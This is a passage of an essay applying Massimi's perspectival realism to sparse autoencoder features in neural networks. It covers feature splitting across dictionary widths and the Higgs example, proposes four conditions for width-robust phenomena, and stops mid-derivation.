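# Perspectival realism about neural network features: which phenomena survive changes of sparse autoencoder width

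## Sparse autoencoders and why their width changes the features found

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to find the properties that a network represents, such as that a passage is in Arabic or that a run of capital letters is a DNA sequence. The researcher chooses the dictionary's length, and two SAEs with dictionaries of different lengths return different lists of properties even when they are trained on the same activity of the same network. This practical choice therefore raises a philosophical question about whether either list describes the network or both are just convenient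 ways of sorting its activity.

### Activations, directions and the trouble with neurons

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron (or unit). For every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads, a layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space combines neurons in fixed proportions, some of which can be negative. Each neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis.

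Explaining a network requires dividing it into parts, and individual neurons are an obvious but often unsuitable choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects early work on single neurons with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and neuroscientists have found the same in brains. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active therefore gives very little information about what the network is doing.

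Part of the explanation is how language models learn. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features (properties of the input), each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features over one that responds to a single feature.

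Most of the interest, though, has gone to another explanation, superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up traces of others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Suppose a network has to store "the text is French" and "the text mentions a dog" in a single number. French can push the number above zero and dogs can push it below. If the two rarely occur together, a readout that keeps only positive values recovers French, and one that keeps only negative values recovers dogs. Shi and colleagues report that as two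 such features grow rarer, this kind of nonlinear readout recovers both almost completely, whereas every linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained.

If networks do this, the parts to look for are directions, there are more of them than neurons, and nobody knows in advance which directions they are.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write **x** for the vector of activations at one place in the network on one token. It has *n* entries. An SAE with *m* latents, in the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out, has two halves. The first is the encoder, which gives latent number *i* the value

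$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The second is the decoder, which combines the values of all the latents into a rebuilt vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The encoder determines which latents fire. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the activations with weights **e**ᵢ, adds an offset *b*ᵢ, and applies a function σ, which in the simplest design replaces negative values with zero. The latent fires on an input if the result, *f*ᵢ, is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by starting from a fixed vector **c** and adding each latent's decoder direction **d**ᵢ in proportion to *f*ᵢ.

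Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss as small as possible. With $x_j$ for entry number $j$ of the real activations and $\hat{x}_j$ for the same entry of the rebuilt ones, the loss on one token is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda\, S(f_1, \ldots, f_m)$$

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that this term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. The sparsity term, on the right, penalizes firing. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, *S* is the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 penalty. Training could cut this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every value and doubling the length of every decoder direction, so they hold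 each decoder direction to length one. The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values on each input.

This loss depends on the network's activations and does not include its outputs. Training an SAE therefore does not guarantee that a latent matters for the network's predictions, and finding one that does is an empirical discovery.

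Bricken and colleagues and many others use the word "feature" for the learned units themselves. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) instead call a component of the SAE a latent, and use "feature" for a property of the studied network's representations or behaviour that a latent may or may not capture. They also point out that there is no single test for whether two latents are the same feature. One can compare their decoder directions, the inputs on which they fire, or their effects on the output, and these comparisons can disagree completely. They prove that two latents from SAEs that both reconstruct perfectly can share a decoder direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion but have perpendicular decoder directions.

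### Width is a choice

The dictionary width, *m*, is the number of latents. The researcher sets it before training, much as one sets the number of bins in a histogram before counting, and training does not change it. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and did most of their detailed work on one with 4,096.

Shi and colleagues separate three quantities that are easy to confuse when looking for the right SAE width: the number of features in the network, which is unknown; the number of dimensions of its activations, which is known; and the width of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Training SAEs at many widths changes the size of the dictionary but doesn't show how many features the network has.

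The usual scores don't identify a best width either. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model from OpenAI, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, though by less as the dictionary grew, while the average number of latents active on a token stayed between about 35 and 44. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of a good decomposition, so they relied on a mixture of reconstruction error, firing rates, toy models and their own inspection.

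In practice, researchers compromise on width. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations. The narrow ones gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, and many latents in the widest were dead, meaning they never fired, so the study used 16. This was a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't show that the networks represent sixteen times as many features as they have dimensions.

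### Feature splitting

A wider dictionary keeps some of a narrower one's latents and adds new ones, but it also replaces others. Bricken and colleagues named this replacement feature splitting. Their best-known example involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

In their narrowest dictionary, with 512 latents, a single latent appears to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 latents, three latents replace it and together seem to cover the same tokens. One fires mostly on letters within base64 and another mostly on digits. The third fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text, which the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. With 16,384 latents, there are many more base64 latents.

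The letter and digit latents also differ in their effects on the model's output. Both raise the probability of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of further digits far less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two neighbouring digits would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The wider SAE has found a distinction that affects the network's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that splitting is always just an artefact.

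Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a narrow dictionary summarizes this set, with each latent standing in for a cluster of similar true features. This picture is attractive because it makes width a matter of resolution. Their data complicate it somewhat, since latents at one width both split and merge to form those at the next, so the refinements do not form a neat tree.

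A more serious difficulty is that the loss favors splitting whether or not the network makes the finer distinction. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another for labradors, with perpendicular decoder directions, and both fire with value 1 on any labrador. The L1 penalty is then 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, about 1.4. An SAE with latents to spare can therefore lower its loss by giving labradors their own latent and keeping the general dog latent silent on them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version of this result: in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when some other latent is also firing, unless the two point the same way. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and all of them met this condition.

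Dorrell shows that, as width grows without limit, one optimal dictionary has a latent for each datapoint. An unlimited dictionary could therefore copy the training data instead of recovering what people meant by the true features. The proof concerns ideal solutions under an L1 penalty and ignores the limits of any particular encoder, and actual SAEs are far narrower. But the loss can also favor extra latents at finite widths. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. A split by itself is therefore weak evidence that the network makes the distinction. The base64 case is more persuasive because the predictions provide separate evidence.

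### Canonical units, and a choice that seems forced

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They report evidence against the hope that SAEs find such units. When they swapped latents between dictionaries, they found that narrow ones miss information that wider ones capture. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a wide one, and it broke many of the wide SAE's latents into interpretable parts. They conclude that no single width yields a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features.

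This seems to leave two positions. A realist about features holds that the network represents certain properties whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it, and that one dictionary lists them correctly, or nearly correctly. On this view, other dictionaries are too coarse, too fine or otherwise mistaken. An instrumentalist holds that latents are only tools for detecting a topic, steering a model's output or predicting its behaviour, and that there is no further question of whether a dictionary gets the network's features right.

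A realist can point out that latents recur. Bricken and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points, fitted a 4,096-latent dictionary to each, and matched every latent in one with its closest counterpart in the other. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, against 0.46 for the best-matched neurons. They officially stay agnostic on whether features are real or "a convenient post-hoc description", but they take this result to suggest that features exist in some sense beyond the individual model. The result is good evidence that the method finds something repeatable, but it doesn't help with width, because both dictionaries were the same width. A realist who wants to say that 4,096 is nearer the truth than 512 or 16,384 needs a reason to prefer that width, and neither the reconstruction error nor the loss provides one. The realist may still reply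 that the right dictionary exists and that SAEs are the wrong tool for finding it. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and none of the very largest SAEs.

Their practical advice is to try several widths and use whichever suits the task. This advice suits instrumentalism but does not require it. It is awkward for instrumentalism that latents are useful for purposes they were not trained for. When Bricken and colleagues removed the contribution of a latent that fires on Arabic script, the network got worse at predicting Arabic script, even though the SAE had not been trained on the network's predictions. If the latent corresponds to nothing in the network, its usefulness here looks like luck.

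Both positions assume that anything real in the network must correspond one-to-one to the entries on a list. The base64 case suggests this could be wrong. One latent became three, so the lists contain different numbers of base64 units, yet the three together appear to fire on the same strings as the one did. Perhaps the lists differ while something they track stays the same. The philosopher of science Michela Massimi has defended a roughly similar realism for science in general, which holds that what is real is the phenomena that scientists can identify from different perspectives. For sparse autoencoders, the corresponding question is what stays the same when the width changes.

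## What Massimi means by a modally robust phenomenon

Perspectival realism holds that science gives us knowledge of a world that doesn't depend on scientists, but that scientists always acquire this knowledge from a particular position, with the instruments, models and standards of their own time and community. Massimi has defended the view in a series of papers and at most length in her 2022 book *Perspectival Realism*. She is a realist about phenomena, such as the bending of cathode rays or the warming of the climate, whereas many realists commit themselves to the truth of theories or the existence of entities such as electrons. Her view depends mostly on the technical meaning she gives "phenomenon".

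For Massimi, a scientific perspective is the actual practice of a scientific community at a given time. It includes the claims the community makes, the experimental, theoretical and technological resources that let it make them reliably, and the principles by which it justifies relying on those resources. A perspective is therefore more than one model or one scientist's opinion.

### Data and phenomena

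Massimi starts from the distinction between data and phenomena that Bogen and Woodward drew in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988). Data are the records produced by experiments or observations, such as thermometer readings, photographs or answers on a memory test, and they provide the evidence for phenomena. Phenomena are relatively stable and general features of the world that a theory might explain or predict, such as Brownian motion or the recency effect in memory (people recall the last items on a list better than those in the middle).

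Someone who measures the melting point of a sample of lead a dozen times will get slightly different readings, because impurities, the thermometer and the person reading it all introduce small errors. A theory of metals might explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, but no such theory explains why the seventh reading was half a degree high. The melting point itself may not appear among the readings. The experimenter infers it from them, usually by averaging, on the assumption that the errors aren't all in the same direction.

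That assumption is about the thermometer and the sample, and nobody can deduce it from the readings. Woodward argues more generally in *Data, Phenomena, and Reliability* (published online in 2022) that the relation between data and phenomena is empirical, whereas standard philosophical accounts of evidence treat it as logical.

Massimi's *From data to phenomena* (2011) questioned some assumptions behind Bogen and Woodward's account of these inferences and suggested a Kantian alternative. A chapter of the same name in her 2022 book asks on what grounds data provide evidence that a particular phenomenon is real. She thinks this question is hard for two familiar positions. A strict empiricist has trouble getting beyond the data, and a realist who traces phenomena to the hidden dispositions of things has to explain how anyone knows about those dispositions. Massimi's solution is to rethink what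 a phenomenon is.

### The definition, clause by clause

Massimi writes that phenomena are "stable events indexed to a particular domain of inquiry" that are also "modally robust across a variety of perspectival data-to-phenomena inferences".

The first clause defines phenomena as events, which excludes things such as the electron, as well as structures, facts and states of affairs. Massimi's examples include the bending of cathode rays, the electrolysis of water, the pollination of honey-producing plants and the growth of a mycelium, the threadlike body of a fungus. An event in this sense can recur, or it can be a process that takes years.

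Phenomena are also indexed to a domain of inquiry, which narrows down which events are candidates. Suppose that while someone works with a cathode ray tube, the beam bends, the glass warms up and an assistant sneezes. Only some of these events are candidates for a phenomenon in the study of electrical discharge, though the sneeze might interest a physiologist.

To be stable, an event has to display what Massimi calls a lawlike dependency among its features. For cathode rays, the dependency is between their electrical nature and the way they respond to a magnetic field. In modern terms, the rays are electrons. An electron of mass $m$, charge $e$ and speed $v$ that moves at right angles to a field of strength $B$ follows a circle of radius

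$$r = \frac{mv}{eB}$$

Doubling the magnetic field halves the radius of the beam's path, and reversing the field bends the beam the other way. The bending is stable because it varies with the field in this regular way, whether or not anyone knows the formula. A flicker caused by a loose wire might be just as striking on the screen, but it would not vary with the field like this.

The last clause, modal robustness, concerns what could happen as well as what does. A modally robust phenomenon could occur under a range of experimental, theoretical and modelling circumstances, and people working from different perspectives could infer it from their data. Philosophers of experiment use "robust" for a result that different procedures agree on, and Karaca (2018), writing about particle physics, extends the word to the procedures themselves. Massimi's notion is broader than agreement between procedures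 because it also covers differences in theory, modelling and a community's standards of justification.

### Two tiers of modality

Stability and robustness both involve possibility, but Massimi puts them on different tiers.

Lawlikeness belongs to the first tier. Massimi treats it as primitive, meaning she doesn't explain it by anything deeper, such as the essences or causal powers of things. It is also independent of perspective. The existence of a lawlike dependency is, in her words, "a fact about nature, not about us", and the dependency stays the same when scientists change their models, concepts or language.

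Massimi distinguishes these dependencies from laws of nature. On David Lewis's account, the laws are the general statements in whichever systematization of the facts best balances simplicity and strength (how informative it is). Massimi adopts a version of this account in which each scientific perspective has its own standards of simplicity, strength and balance. She also develops this version in *A perspectivalist better best system account of lawhood* (2018). Two communities could therefore disagree about which statements are laws while studying the same dependencies. Some dependencies, especially outside physics, may never appear in anyone's list of laws.

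Modal robustness belongs to the second tier, and Massimi calls it a secondary quality, a term from early modern philosophy. A tomato's shape is a primary quality, which it has however anyone perceives it, while its redness is a secondary quality, which on many accounts depends partly on how the tomato affects creatures with eyes like ours. Modal robustness likewise depends on more than a stable event, which is independent of perspective. It also depends on data that provide evidence of the event's stability and on communities that can infer that stability from the data, and neither of these is independent of perspective.

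A slightly odd consequence of this is that in a world without scientists, the same stable events would take place but none of them would be a phenomenon in Massimi's sense. She accepts this, saying that stable events would be exactly the same without the perspectives people have developed, but that what makes a stable event a phenomenon depends on us. So although she describes her view as realism about phenomena, only the stable event and its lawlike dependencies exist regardless of us.

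### The decay of the Higgs boson

Massimi's main example of modal robustness is the decay of the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered at CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2012. The example is useful because nobody sees the decay itself. *Igniting Realism*, a paper on realism in particle physics, points out that particles like the Higgs are so short-lived or so hard to isolate that physicists detect them only through decay products or other traces.

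Here is how the inference goes for one type of decay, in which the boson turns into two photons. The detector records signals from which physicists estimate the photons' energies, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the angle $\theta$ between their paths. They then calculate

$$mc^2 = \sqrt{2E_1E_2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

If both photons came from the decay of a single particle, $m$ is that particle's mass. Many other processes in the collider produce pairs of photons, but their values of $m$ spread out smoothly. Physicists therefore plot the values from a large number of collisions and look for a bump on top of the smooth background. They found one at a mass of about 125 GeV. Physicists cannot identify any individual pair of photons with certainty as the product of a Higgs decay. The data are detector signals, and physicists infer the phenomenon from a great many of them.

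Higgs boson decay fits Massimi's definition well. The decay is an event in the domain of high-energy physics. It is stable in her sense because it follows fixed dependencies, regardless of how long the boson lasts, which is predicted to be only about 10⁻²² seconds. According to the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, a Higgs boson with a mass of 125 GeV decays into a pair of bottom quarks a little under 60 percent of the time and into two photons about 0.2 percent of the time.

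As for robustness, two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the boson with differently designed detectors. ATLAS measures photon energies mainly with liquid argon, and CMS uses lead tungstate crystals. Both teams also looked for a different type of decay, into four electrons or muons, and found a signal at about the same mass. Each of these inferences relied on simulations, statistical thresholds and much theory, and a community without colliders could not have made any of them. But the decays didn't depend on physicists' ability to infer them. Cosmic rays have presumably been producing Higgs bosons in the upper atmosphere for billions of years.

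The example also shows an advantage of committing to events. King (2021) points out in *Conjectures and Disconfirmations* that people take the discovery to have confirmed the Standard Model's version of the Higgs boson, although many other models are compatible with the data. One is minimal supersymmetry, which adds a partner for each known particle. A realist about theories has to say which of these models the data support. Massimi can commit to the decay, which physicists can infer using either the Standard Model or minimal supersymmetry.

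This advantage has a limit, because "the decay of the Higgs boson" is a theoretical description. Someone who rejected all the available models of the Higgs might accept only that an unstable particle with a mass of about 125 GeV sometimes decays into two photons. Both descriptions refer to the same event, but the first includes much more theory. The definition doesn't by itself determine how much of a description must survive a change of perspective for scientists to be talking about the same phenomenon.

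### Vantage points, vanishing points and blueprints

In the Higgs case, models help physicists get from data to an event. Massimi's account of how models do this begins with painting. A picture in perspective shows a scene from a vantage point, so some objects look large and others are partly hidden. Its lines also converge on one or more vanishing points, which is why a flat canvas can look like a window onto a space behind it. Massimi thinks scientific representations can be perspectival in both ways.

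The vantage point affects how a model represents its target. Potochnik, in a critical notice of the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, cites Massimi's example of the shell model, which represents the atomic nucleus as a set of concentric orbitals for the purpose of studying isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons). A physicist with a different purpose might represent the same nucleus differently. The vanishing point stands for what the representation is directed towards, which the vantage point doesn't determine. Massimi sees no conflict between the two, since a single painting has both a vantage point and vanishing points.

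Massimi compares models to architectural blueprints and calls them "inferential blueprints". A blueprint is partial and often distorts what it shows. Several people may contribute to it over time, and different trades use it to work out different things about the same house. *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, a review of the book in *Philosophy*, explains how this works for nuclear stability. Mineralogists, meteorologists, chemists and others collected data on how common different isotopes are. To learn about nuclear stability from these data, physicists needed a model of the nucleus that explained why only some nuclei are stable.

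Inferences that models support often take the form "if *x* is the case, *y* will be the case". Massimi reads the second part as containing a hidden "can" or "might", relative to what a community knows. A model lets scientists suppose a physically conceivable situation and work out what could follow. On her view, exploring such possibilities is often the only way scientists can find out what is actually the case.

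### Inconsistent models

Different models of the same thing often contradict each other, which is a serious problem for realists who think several of them give us knowledge. In the liquid drop model, the nucleus is something like a drop of fluid, with protons and neutrons that interact strongly with their neighbours. In the shell model, each proton or neutron moves almost independently in its own orbital. If both models describe what the nucleus is like, it seems to have incompatible properties. If only one of them is right, it is hard to see why physicists need the others.

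Massimi's *Perspectivism* (2017) describes two attempted perspectival solutions and an objection to each. Paul Teller argues that models are idealizations, so several imprecise ones can advance our knowledge even though none gives us the exact truth. Margaret Morrison objects that some thirty inconsistent models of the nucleus, even taken together, fail to answer basic questions about the nuclear force. Perspectivism then looks like a sophisticated form of instrumentalism. Alexander Rueger suggests that the conflicting properties are really relations between the target and a perspective. Anjan Chakravartty replies that an ordinary realist can say the same thing more simply, without treating the facts as perspectival, because an object has many dispositions and different experimental conditions bring out different ones.

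In the 2022 book Massimi rejects two assumptions that she thinks generate the contradiction. One is that an accurate model, even a partial one, must map its relevant features one-to-one onto those of its target. The other is that the model's claims are true because the target has certain essential properties. Under both assumptions, the liquid drop and shell models ascribe incompatible essential properties to the same nucleus. If models are guides to inference, they need not ascribe essential properties to the nucleus.

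This works well for some inferences. A physicist using the liquid drop model might conclude that a heavy nucleus would be easier to split if it had more protons, because of their electrical repulsion. The shell model supports the conclusion that a nucleus with exactly 50 protons will be unusually tightly bound. This fits the fact that tin, which has 50 protons, has ten stable isotopes, more than any other element. Both conclusions can be true, even though the models contradict each other about how protons and neutrons move.

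But denying that models map onto the world doesn't help when two models support contradictory predictions about the same event, because at least one prediction is still false. It also leaves Morrison's question unanswered, since we may know a great deal about which nuclei are stable without knowing which model, if any, correctly describes the inside of a nucleus. Massimi would probably not see this as a defect. She thinks questions about what exists are best left to scientists, and realism should explain how people come to have reliable knowledge of nature.

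### Is this a form of antirealism?

Massimi is a realist about stable events and the lawlike dependencies that make them stable. She also holds that the way the world is determines whether a scientific claim is true. In her view, scientific communities draw the inferences that turn stable events into phenomena, justify their claims, decide which dependencies to call laws, and group phenomena into natural kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes the perspectival parts of views like this as concessions to antirealism that are meant to preserve some realism. Critics disagree about whether they do.

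In *Small-r realism*, a draft book chapter, John Norton (2026) argues that evidence can give strong, though always fallible, support to truths about the world, and he classifies perspectival realism as a form of antirealism. He mainly criticises Ronald Giere, who compared scientific knowledge to colour vision and held that claims to truth are always relative to a perspective. Norton replies that science routinely gets beyond perspectives. For example, from the fact that a surface looks yellow to us, we can infer something objective about which frequencies of light it reflects.

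He also discusses the detection in August 2017 of a gravitational wave signal that lasted about 100 seconds and was followed by a burst of gamma rays. Telescopes then observed the source in several kinds of light, from X-rays to radio waves, and astronomers concluded that two neutron stars had merged in a galaxy called NGC 4993. According to Norton, Giere would allow them to say only that they had detected a merger in the gravitational wave perspective, a merger in the X-ray perspective, and so on, but not that there was a merger.

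Norton quotes Massimi's 2017 chapter, where she denies that there can be "an objective, unique, true description of the way the world is" once we accept that scientific knowledge always comes from a vantage point. He concludes that a view that rules out objectivity in principle is not a form of realism.

The same chapter contains a good reply. The sentence comes from a discussion of Hilary Putnam's attack on the "God's eye view", the idea that exactly one description of the world is true and complete. Massimi later objects that both sides of the debate conflate objectivity, in this God's-eye sense, with truth. She rejects the God's eye view, but accepts that the world is independent of our minds and perspectives, that we should read scientific language literally, and that accepting a theory means believing it is true, in the sense that it corresponds to the world. She also says that ancient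 Greek astronomers were wrong about crystalline spheres, since there are none, and that a perspective cannot make its own claims true. Massimi (2012), in *Scientific perspectivism*, had already presented the view as mainly about how we gain scientific knowledge, rather than what kinds of facts we know.

Massimi can also say exactly what the astronomers said about the neutron stars. Communities with different instruments and models inferred the same event, much as physicists did with the Higgs. Norton's example, which is a problem for Giere, comes close to illustrating Massimi's view.

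Part of the 2017 chapter gives Norton some support, because Massimi suggests there that a perspective helps to set the conditions under which a claim is true. Her example is the claim that water is viscous. It has one meaning in hydrodynamics, where viscosity is a basic property of a fluid, and needs translating for statistical mechanics, where water is a collection of molecules. She denies that the same claim could be true in one perspective and false in the other. Still, if perspectives help to determine what it takes for a claim to be true, truth does not depend entirely on the world. Norton mentions this idea of contextualized truth in a footnote, citing both the chapter and the book. But the book's introduction is clearer. It says that perspectives supply justifications and the conditions under which scientists may assert a claim, but that no particular perspective sets the claim's truth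 conditions. If that is her considered view, Norton's charge fails.

### Realist or perspectival, but not both?

The reply to Norton makes Massimi look a lot like an ordinary realist, and other critics have turned this into a dilemma. The realist part of her view rests on stable events and lawlike dependencies, which are the same from every perspective. The perspectival part concerns how communities justify claims and pick out phenomena, and many antirealists could accept all of that. On this reading, Massimi has combined two familiar positions without reconciling them.

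Massimi's best reply is that she is offering a theory of knowledge, and knowledge involves both a world and someone who knows about it. Suppose two teams of surveyors measure a mountain from different valleys. Its height doesn't depend on where they stand, but their sightlines and calculations do. It would be strange to fault this account because its objective part is separate from its part about the surveyors. The two parts are also connected, since the mountain explains why the teams get the same answer, and their agreement is evidence that they have measured it correctly. Massimi similarly describes stable events as a "tether" that lets different communities repeatedly identify the same phenomenon. An instrumentalist can accept that the communities agree but doesn't accept this explanation of why they do, so Massimi's combined view goes beyond its perspectival half.

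That answers the second half of the dilemma, but the first half is harder to answer because Massimi herself says that stable events don't depend on perspectives. Most scientific realists already accept that what people are justified in believing depends on their evidence and methods, and therefore on when and where they live. So I don't think she has found a middle ground between realism and antirealism. Her view is better understood as a selective realism, which is committed to only some of what science tells us. Massimi (2022), in *Perspectival ontology*, calls phenomena the minimal unit of ontological commitment, and in her book she denies that there is any privileged catalogue of the units that make up the world. A traditional realist could reject both claims, so her view is still distinctive.

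It is also unclear how to tell whether a dependency is lawlike. Massimi treats lawlikeness as primitive, so there is nothing deeper to check, and every test of it uses some community's instruments and assumptions. Communities that share a mistaken assumption could all infer the same nonexistent event. As a partial remedy, Massimi argues in her 2017 chapter that later communities can check whether an older claim still meets the standards by which people first accepted it. Crystalline spheres failed this test once astronomers had better data on planetary orbits, whereas Fresnel's nineteenth-century equations for light have largely survived it. But these checks are fallible too. Agreement across perspectives is therefore evidence that an event is stable, but weaker evidence when the perspectives share assumptions that could have led them all to the same mistake.

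## Applying the definition to a network: a test across widths

No published work appears to apply Massimi's account to sparse autoencoders, so any such application is an argument built from two separate literatures, not Massimi's own view. Some of her terms apply easily to networks, but others fit badly, which limits what agreement between dictionaries can show.

### Matching the terms

Massimi's phenomena are events, and a feature is a property, so a feature can't be a phenomenon in her sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit because they can't see them. Massimi would start with what the particles do. In a language model, the corresponding event happens whenever the model runs on a certain kind of text. For example, when the model processes a base64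 string, its activations at some layer shift in a characteristic way, and further base64 characters become more probable in its output. The domain of inquiry is then how this network processes text at this layer.

The lawlike dependency is whatever makes the event regular. It covers how the activations change when the text changes, and how the output changes when a researcher alters the activations. Bricken and colleagues found part of such a dependency when they removed their Arabic latent and the network became worse at Arabic.

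The data include the activations, saved while the network reads a body of text, and the firing records, which list the tokens on which each latent fires and how strongly. Dictionaries of different widths produce different firing records from the same activations. A researcher infers something about the network from these records, the decoder directions, and perhaps the effects of switching latents off. This is the inference from data to phenomena. The trained dictionary, together with the researcher's methods for interpreting it, serves as the perspective.

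### Where the fit is poor

The biggest mismatch is that a perspective, in Massimi's sense, is a community's whole practice, and changing the width is more like changing the magnification on a microscope than consulting a different science. Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries came from one team with one set of standards and differed mainly in their width.

Potochnik has a related doubt about Massimi's own examples. Massimi defines perspectives so broadly that it is unclear how often communities negotiate across them. Potochnik suspects that the negotiations Massimi describes may take place within partly shared perspectives. If so, the differences between perspectives may not be what gives us knowledge. Massimi herself says that perspectives overlap.

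This doubt makes the widths look less unusual, since sharing a great deal may be normal even in Massimi's best cases. But it also makes agreement across widths less impressive. Varying the width covers at most a small part of the "modelling circumstances" in her definition of modal robustness, so a candidate that survives the variation is robust across widths, which is a weaker property than modal robustness.

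The data are also unusual because a saved activation is an exact copy of part of the network's state, whereas a thermometer reading is separate from the lead it measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers can observe a network with complete precision, repeat their experiments perfectly and intervene wherever they like. Activations therefore have little of the error that scatters thermometer readings. Errors come instead from the SAE, which leaves part of each activation unexplained and may divide up the rest badly.

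Lawlikeness is harder to apply to a network. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so every regularity in its behaviour, even an accidental one, follows exactly from its weights. For example, the network has an exact average activation on tokens whose position in a corpus is a prime number, but nobody would expect that average to help predict its behaviour on another corpus. Massimi offers no method for telling a real dependency from such an accident. The best practical substitute is to check whether a regularity holds on new text and under new interventions.

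### Four conditions

With those allowances, a candidate phenomenon passes a test across widths if it meets four conditions.

1. Inferability: the same rule yields the candidate from every dictionary in a stated range of widths.
2. Agreement: the versions of the candidate from different dictionaries differ by no more than a stated tolerance.
3. Projection: each version supports correct claims about inputs and interventions that played no part in finding it.
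4. Non-triviality: the versions would not have agreed whatever the dictionaries contained, and the training objective alone does not guarantee that they agree.

Write $c_m$ for the version that the rule yields from the dictionary of width $m$. The agreement condition then says that, for every two widths $m$ and $m'$ in the range,

$$d(c_m, c_{m'}) \le \tau$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two versions are and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The right measure depends on the candidate. For a class of inputs it might be the share of tokens on which the two versions disagree, and for a causal effect it might be the difference between the changes in output probability.

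The range of widths has to be limited because nothing would survive every width. A dictionary with one latent can distinguish almost nothing, and by Dorrell's result, an unlimited one can end up with a latent for each datapoint. This doesn't count against realism, because a real phenomenon, such as the decay of the Higgs boson, need not be detectable with every instrument. But researchers need an independent reason to exclude a width, such as a very high reconstruction error. If they could exclude widths just for failing to show the candidate, they could make any candidate look robust.

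The rule has to be the same at every width for a similar reason. If a researcher can keep picking latents until the tokens on which they fire match a chosen set, a dictionary with 100,000 latents has enough combinations to match a great many sets, including some that correspond to nothing in the network. The rule should select latents without using the chosen set, or the researcher should show that it fails when applied to arbitrary sets of tokens.

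### Agreement that comes for free

Without the non-triviality condition, the most robust things in a network would be its weights and its input-output function. Both are the same whichever dictionary one uses, because training an SAE doesn't change the network. But researchers already know both exactly, so it would be strange for a realist to count them as discoveries.

Excluding everything that the weights determine would be too strict, though, because they determine everything the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network's properties depend entirely on low-level mathematical facts and still hold that people who know all those facts can fail to understand the network. A better check is to replace each dictionary's latents with random directions and apply the same rule. The input-output function stays the same, so its stability does not depend on what the dictionaries learned.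 Any candidate that also stays the same fails the check.

The training objective produces a subtler kind of free agreement. All the SAEs learn to rebuild the same activations. If two of them produce reconstructions $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_1$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_2$ of an activation $\mathbf{x}$, with errors of length $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, then

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_1 - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_2\| \le \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_1 - \mathbf{x}\| + \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_2\| = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

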